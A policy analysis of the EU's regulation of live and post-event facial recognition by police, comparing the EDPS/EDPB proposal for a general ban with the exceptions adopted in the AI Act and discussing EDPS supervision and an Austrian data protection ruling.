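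European Digital Rights (EDRi) replied in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* that data protection law was a strong basis but had loopholes. The national authorities that judge individual cases under this law also wanted a ban, which suggests that the law was not enough. A ban would prohibit little more if existing law already forbids nearly all such systems. But if that law permits systems like the one at Brøndby's stadium, it protects people less than its supporters suggest.

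In Rasmus Andresen's *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021), forty members of the European Parliament warned that new rules might weaken existing ones, because a leaked draft could be read as a new legal basis for surveillance that was then unlawful. The published proposal partly addressed this concern by stating that it was not intended to provide a legal basis for processing personal data, so a government would still need its own law.

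The member states had a different complaint, which the Council presidency raised on 31 May in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The presidency asked how proportionate it was to ban the police from using live identification when data protection law allowed others to use it under certain exceptions. The regulators had noticed the same inconsistency but wanted to remove it by banning live identification for everyone. The presidency's point is a fair criticism of the Commission's proposal but not an argument against a general ban.

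### Judges and national governments

Von der Leyen thought safeguards could keep the exceptions narrow. The police would need clear indications and authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Use of the system would be limited in time and place and subject to "4-eyes" human control.

The regulators doubted that such conditions would prevent continuous use. They also objected that the Commission seemed to have forgotten that data protection obligations apply to everyone who is monitored, not only to suspects. A judge who receives a request about a dangerous fugitive will naturally concentrate on the fugitive, and no one represents the passengers who would also be monitored. The regulators' doubt about continuous use was still a prediction, and they offered no figures on how often judges would approve requests. The prediction would be wrong if, for example, a judge allowed two cameras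 for one afternoon and refused to renew the permission.

The Commission had considered stronger controls. Its leaked draft would have required the authorising body to publish a summary of each planned use for 15 working days of public comment and to inform the EDPB of its draft decision. According to *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the Commission dropped these steps because they seemed too burdensome. A 15-day comment period would have been reasonable for a camera network that the police planned months ahead, though too slow for a kidnapping.

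Participants at the workshop also attributed the Commission's caution to the division of powers in the EU, where national security remains a national responsibility and policing largely does too. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had argued that public security could justify facial recognition under strict conditions. This explains why a complete ban was politically difficult, but it doesn't show that the EU lacked the power to adopt one outside national security, because the Commission had already used the EU's data protection powers to prohibit most live police identification. Responses to the consultation on the White Paper were also split, with 28% of respondents supporting a general ban in public spaces and 29.2% wanting specific EU rules or guidelines before anyone could use such systems there.

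### Harmless uses

Read literally, the general ban covers many uses that the regulators probably did not mean to prohibit. A woman who unlocks her phone with her face at a bus stop is using AI to recognise a human feature in a publicly accessible space, and so is a traveller at an automated passport gate. But the argument in the joint opinion concerns remote identification, and Wiewiórowski had just defended passport checks on the IAPP panel. Legislators could exclude verification from the ban in a single clause.

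Von der Leyen's example of helping visually impaired people is harder to deal with. Glasses might, for instance, tell a blind man which of his friends is approaching. The friends may have agreed to be in his database, but the glasses must also scan strangers to rule them out. This is identification in public, though with a small database and a sympathetic purpose. The regulators could allow it, but their ban would then no longer apply "in any context". Prohibiting it would deprive the blind man of something useful to spare strangers a rather small intrusion.

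### Searches that save lives

The most difficult case for the regulators is a search that could save someone's life. Gross cited a kidnapped child and a credible threat of a terrorist attack at a football match, where police might switch on cameras a few hours beforehand. These examples were hypothetical, not evidence that the technology had found anyone, but it is easy to imagine it doing so. In that case, scanning a crowd for an afternoon may well be proportionate.

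The regulators did not discuss the case of the missing child in their paragraphs on the ban. The EDPS came closer to addressing it in November 2021, when Xabier Lareo, an EDPS official, presented the office's position. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reported that he warned of function creep even from cameras set up for one of the exceptions, such as finding missing children. He also wanted the AI Act to cover private security and the enforcement of COVID restrictions. The office held that a ban with exceptions still implied mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU*.

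This reply focuses on the network that makes a single search possible. A station can scan for a kidnapped child within minutes only if the cameras and software are already there, which means they are there every other day too. The reply works well against permanent installations but is weaker against a van with cameras that the police bring to a football match and drive away afterwards. Against the van, the regulators would have to rely on their other arguments and tell the child's parents that the crowd's privacy matters more than the search.

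## The police exceptions in the final AI Act and his response

### From the Council's position to the December deal

The member states settled their position first, agreeing on a text in the Council on 6 December 2022. According to CDT Europe, a digital rights group, the text weakened the Commission's prohibition on live police identification and exempted police and migration authorities from some requirements for high-risk systems.

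Three months later, on 7 March, Wiewiórowski argued for a much stricter law at a conference hosted by Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. In *Towards the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Wiewiórowski (2023) said that remote biometric identification was not a problem in itself and was already used successfully. He objected to its use in public spaces, where it would process the data of an "indiscriminate and disproportionate" number of people to identify a few. He said this amounted to mass surveillance and called the essence of people's rights into question. He argued that a "blanket ban" was the only effective solution because sufficient safeguards were impossible.

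In 2020 his office still expected that safeguards would allow the moratorium to end. He did not say which safeguards he had considered since then. Some would clearly reduce the harm, because a judge can limit the watchlist, the hours and the number of cameras, but the cameras would still scan passers-by. His claim therefore holds only if scanning passers-by is unacceptable whatever the purpose.

He cited the Oviedo Convention as a precedent. This Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, which 29 countries had ratified, bans heritable editing of the human genome. It shows that European states can ban a use of technology outright. That ban was probably easier to agree on, though, because police forces weren't asking to use the technology.

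He was also "very concerned" by a proposal to exclude the EU's large migration databases from the Act. The adopted text instead gave systems that start operating before August 2027 until the end of 2030 to comply.

Parliament came close to his view. In June 2023 it backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Its text applied to private operators as well as the police, but would still have let the police search recordings for the suspect in a serious crime if a judge agreed. His proposed ban would not have allowed this.

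On 24 October, as the negotiations entered their last stage, Wiewiórowski repeated his call to prohibit AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. These included automated recognition of human features in public spaces, because it is intrusive and affects human dignity (EDPS, 2023). Most of the EDPS press release, however, dealt with its future role as AI supervisor of the EU institutions. The EDPS asked for clear powers, enough money and staff, the right to receive complaints, and a vote on the management board of the planned AI Office.

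By then Parliament was seriously considering limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. On 8 December, after three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal that let the police use live identification under certain conditions.

### What the police may do with live cameras

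Article 5(1)(h) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The police may use such systems only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
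- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence that is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The third exception is much narrower than the Commission proposed. Annex II lists 16 kinds of offence instead of 32, and the sentence threshold rose from three years to four. The list still includes murder, rape, terrorism and drug trafficking, but no longer includes fraud or product piracy. The other two exceptions are broader. The Commission had mentioned missing children as an example of potential crime victims, but the final text covers missing people of any age. A terrorist threat no longer has to be imminent and can instead be "foreseeable", which gives the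 police far more discretion.

Police can use these exceptions only after their government passes a national law that allows some or all of them. The government must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days. The police must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. For each use, they need permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority, who must be satisfied that the use is necessary, proportionate and no broader than it needs to be in time, area and the people sought. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

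In an emergency, police can start using the system without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. DATUREX, a German data protection firm that reproduces recital 35 of the Act, also quotes the rule that no decision with an adverse legal effect on someone can be based on the system's output alone. An officer who gets an alert therefore needs some other ground to make an arrest.

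The police must report each use to the data protection authority and to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Both authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures. In 2021 the regulators predicted that there would always be enough suspects to keep the cameras running. The Act sets no maximum number of hours, cameras or permissions, so a large city could in principle run one lawful search after another. The figures should show whether any city does this, provided they are detailed enough.

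### A lighter rule for recordings

The Act classifies post identification systems as high-risk but does not prohibit their use. Article 26(10) regulates how the police use them to search for a suspect or a convicted person. The police need permission from a judicial or administrative authority but can ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. The administrative authority doesn't have to be independent, though its decision must be binding and open to review by a court. The search may concern any criminal offence, not only those in Annex II.

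The police need no permission, however, for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption may matter more than the rule, because it covers detectives who have a picture of a burglar and want a name, which is probably the most common reason to run such a search.

Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Police could lawfully search for one demonstrator who threw a stone, but not identify everyone at the demonstration just to have a list of names. To find the stone-thrower, the software may still have to process many other faces in the footage.

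The December deal had sounded stricter than the adopted Act. In *EU proposal of the AI regulation adopted*, the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, summarised the deal as requiring either prior judicial authorisation or a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a "serious criminal offence". The adopted version of that rule does not include the word "serious".

### Four cases

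The table compares the Act with the general ban that Wiewiórowski and the EDPB proposed in 2021, and that he defended again in 2023.

| Case | Under the AI Act | Under the general ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan a station live for a missing child | Allowed if national law provides for it and a judge or independent authority agrees, within 24 hours in an emergency | Prohibited |
| Police later search footage of a protest for a suspect | Allowed if linked to an offence, with permission within 48 hours, but no permission needed for a first identification | Prohibited |
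| A shop scans customers for people it has barred | Not covered by the Act's prohibition; the system is high-risk, and the GDPR determines whether the shop may use it | Prohibited |
| An EU agency scans an airport hall to identify travellers for migration control | Not covered by the prohibition, because the purpose is not law enforcement; the system is high-risk, and the EDPS supervises the agency | Prohibited |

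Under the Act, a judge must decide whether this particular search for the missing child justifies the burden on the other travellers, which seems a reasonable question. Wiewiórowski's ban would rule the search out in advance.

His ban looks better in the protest case. The regulators argued in 2021 that recordings can deter protesters, as live cameras do. That point still holds, yet the Act regulates recordings much more lightly.

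The Act changes little for shops. Recital 38 confirms that live identification for purposes other than law enforcement needs no authorisation under the Act, so a case like Mercadona's would still be decided under the GDPR.

The airport case depends on where the camera is. The Act's recitals exclude border control areas from publicly accessible spaces, but they don't exclude the departure hall. Wiewiórowski's objection would apply in the hall but not at the passport gates, which he has accepted since 2019. If the agency were looking for criminal suspects in the hall, the prohibition would apply, and the search would need a basis in the law of the country where the airport is.

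### Was the compromise worth it?

"It was long and intense, but the effort was worth it," Benifei said in a statement that Biometric Update quoted in *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, presented the outcome as a limit on police use of biometric identification, in a law that would protect fundamental rights while letting businesses grow. In recital 33, which the website Springlex reproduces, the legislators justified the exceptions by writing that a substantial public interest outweighs the risks in a few narrowly defined situations.

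Parliament also got some bans in return. The Act bans building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage, which is how Clearview AI built its collection. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so the bank Wiewiórowski described in 2021, which secretly monitored its tellers' emotions, would now be breaking the law. He had asked for wider bans in all these areas. Parliament might have lost some of the Act's bans if it had held out for a complete ban on live identification, because the Council had to approve the Act too.

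Critics saw the ban as mostly a set of rules for using the systems it prohibits. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the Act would, for the first time in the EU, introduce conditions for using these systems. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, called the ban "only" a prohibition in principle, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. The German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn called the final text an "attack on civil rights", Biometric Update reported in *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

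The complaint from Reclaim Your Face is stronger politically than legally, because police still cannot use live facial recognition in a country that has not passed a law allowing it. But a minister who wants such a law can now propose a bill that copies the AI Act's exceptions, which is easier to defend than one written from scratch.

In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi advised campaigners that member states can also ban live biometric identification by police completely and extend the ban to private companies. The argument Wiewiórowski lost at EU level will therefore be repeated in each member state, and people's protection will depend on which country they are in.

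### What he said about the final text

Wiewiórowski has been critical of the Act in general, but there is little on record from him about its police exceptions.

In March 2024, three months after the AI Act deal, the EDPS (2024) said it was "deeply concerned" that a draft Council of Europe treaty on AI contained no "red lines" prohibiting unacceptable uses. So the office still supported outright bans, but this statement concerned a different text and did not mention biometrics. The foreword to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) described Wiewiórowski's call for prohibitions as part of the previous year's work.

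Wiewiórowski (2024) made his harshest criticism of the Act in May 2024, in *Devising a trajectory towards a just and fair future*. He described the Act as internal market legislation for selling AI systems and said people would not find in it "any serious answers on how to protect fundamental rights". He also said its enforcement lacked safeguards that data protection law provides, such as an independent supervisor. This criticism is too sweeping, since the Act bans several practices outright and requires a rights assessment before live police identification. He did not discuss the police exceptions there.

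Wiewiórowski addressed the police exceptions in September 2024 in Karlstad, Sweden. The Swedish government had announced in June that it planned to use real-time facial recognition on public surveillance cameras to identify suspects. In *Annual Privacy Forum 2024*, Wiewiórowski (2024) noted that the Act generally banned this but allowed exceptions for law enforcement. He recalled the concerns in the joint opinion, called for a thorough risk assessment and strong safeguards, and predicted that the Swedish system would be "an early test" of the Act and a reference for other member states.

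Eighteen months before the Karlstad speech, he had said that sufficient safeguards were impossible. In Karlstad he discussed safeguards without saying that they would be enough or that he had changed his mind. The exceptions were law by then, and a regulator who wants to influence how a government applies them has to talk about safeguards. His silence about the exceptions in other speeches does not show that he accepted them.

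He has spoken more warmly of the Act when discussing his new duties. In *Annual Report 2024*, his April 2025 speech presenting his office's work to Parliament, Wiewiórowski (2025) called the Act's entry into force a "milestone for the European Union".

### Supervising AI in the EU's own institutions

The Act made the EDPS responsible for AI in EU institutions, bodies and agencies. Wiewiórowski (2026) described his office's three supervisory roles in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of Parliament in March 2026. As market surveillance authority, the office checks that the AI systems used by these institutions, bodies and agencies comply with the Act. As a notified body, it assesses certain high-risk systems before use, notably those for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. It also remains the data protection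 authority for the same institutions, bodies and agencies.

He may therefore have to certify the kind of system he wanted to keep out of public spaces. If a system meets the Act's technical requirements, his office can hardly fail it because he preferred a different law. As data protection authority, it could still object if the agency's use of the system were unnecessary or disproportionate, but an office that has approved a system may be slow to find fault with it later. Wiewiórowski said he had made the AI unit organisationally independent of the data protection staff and was considering new rules for how the two cooperate.

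The unit is small, with seven posts in the 2025 budget and three reassigned staff, according to *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*, a presentation by one of its policy officers (Parisini, 2025). The office can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice, while a company risks up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The office also failed to keep a vote at European level and attends the AI Board, where the member states coordinate enforcement, only as an observer.

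Before the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the office wrote to the institutions and asked them to look for prohibited practices, stop any they found and report back. They reported none, but this is only partly reassuring because the institutions were assessing themselves. A separate voluntary survey found that high-risk uses were most common in employment and in security and justice. Europol and the border agency Frontex work in security and justice, and EDPS staff have made study visits to both agencies.

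Wiewiórowski has the power to decide on Europol's use of facial recognition, and his office assesses each proposed use separately. In *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*, Wiewiórowski (2024) told the parliamentarians who oversee the agency that he had "carefully avoided granting any blanket greenlight" to police biometrics. In February 2025, he explained the test in *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group* (Wiewiórowski, 2025), saying that the need for the data must be "absolute" and that Europol must keep the data to a minimum.

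One use he thought would pass was facial recognition to connect different series of child sexual abuse images. His office then focused on whether the technology was reliable and free of biases that could lead to misidentification. He wanted police to treat matches as leads and keep them separate from facts they know to be accurate.

This is mostly consistent with a blanket ban in public. Europol's software compares images that are already evidence of a crime, so it doesn't require scanning a station full of commuters. Still, the example weakens any suggestion that police facial recognition is wrong in itself, and a supporter of the exceptions could ask why a judge shouldn't apply the same strict test to a camera at a station. Wiewiórowski would have to answer that the camera would scan all the commuters too.

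### Guidelines and amendments

The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices in February 2025. They are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. During the consultation, the EDPS had pointed out definitions that could be clearer. In a presentation that April, Parisini said the office was "happy to note" that the guidelines were detailed and often took data protection law into account. This was a staff member's general assessment of guidelines on all eight prohibitions, and it doesn't show what Wiewiórowski thinks of the part on live identification.

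In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that would delay the high-risk rules, including Article 26(10) on recordings. These rules had been due to apply from August 2026 (Eunews, 2026). In his March speech, Wiewiórowski mentioned the proposal only to say that his office and the EDPB supported its goal of simplifying cooperation between the Act's enforcers and the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

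### A protest photo in Vienna

A decision in Austria shows how far the older law can limit facial recognition on recordings. In March 2023 the police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and compared the picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped because they found no wrongdoing. He learned about the facial recognition only when he asked the police for his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works complained on his behalf, and in July 2026 it announced in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that it had won.

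The police had relied on a general provision about comparing identification data. Legislators had written it with fingerprints in mind, and it did not mention facial recognition. According to the group, the authority found the provision too vague. It also held that safeguards have to be in the law itself, so internal police rules could not replace them. The group concludes that every search since 2020 that relied on this provision alone was unlawful. This conclusion goes beyond the single case before the authority, but it follows naturally from the authority's reasoning.

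The authority applied the Law Enforcement Directive, not the AI Act. Even if Article 26(10) had been in force, it might not have helped the man much, because the police could have argued that they were making an initial identification of a suspect and needed no permission. The general ban would have prohibited the search.

Supporters of the existing law can fairly call the case a success, but it took more than three years and depended on a man asking for his file. The success may also be temporary, because the authority objected to the quality of the Austrian statute, and parliament can replace it with one that names facial recognition, adds safeguards and still lets the police compare protesters' faces with the database.
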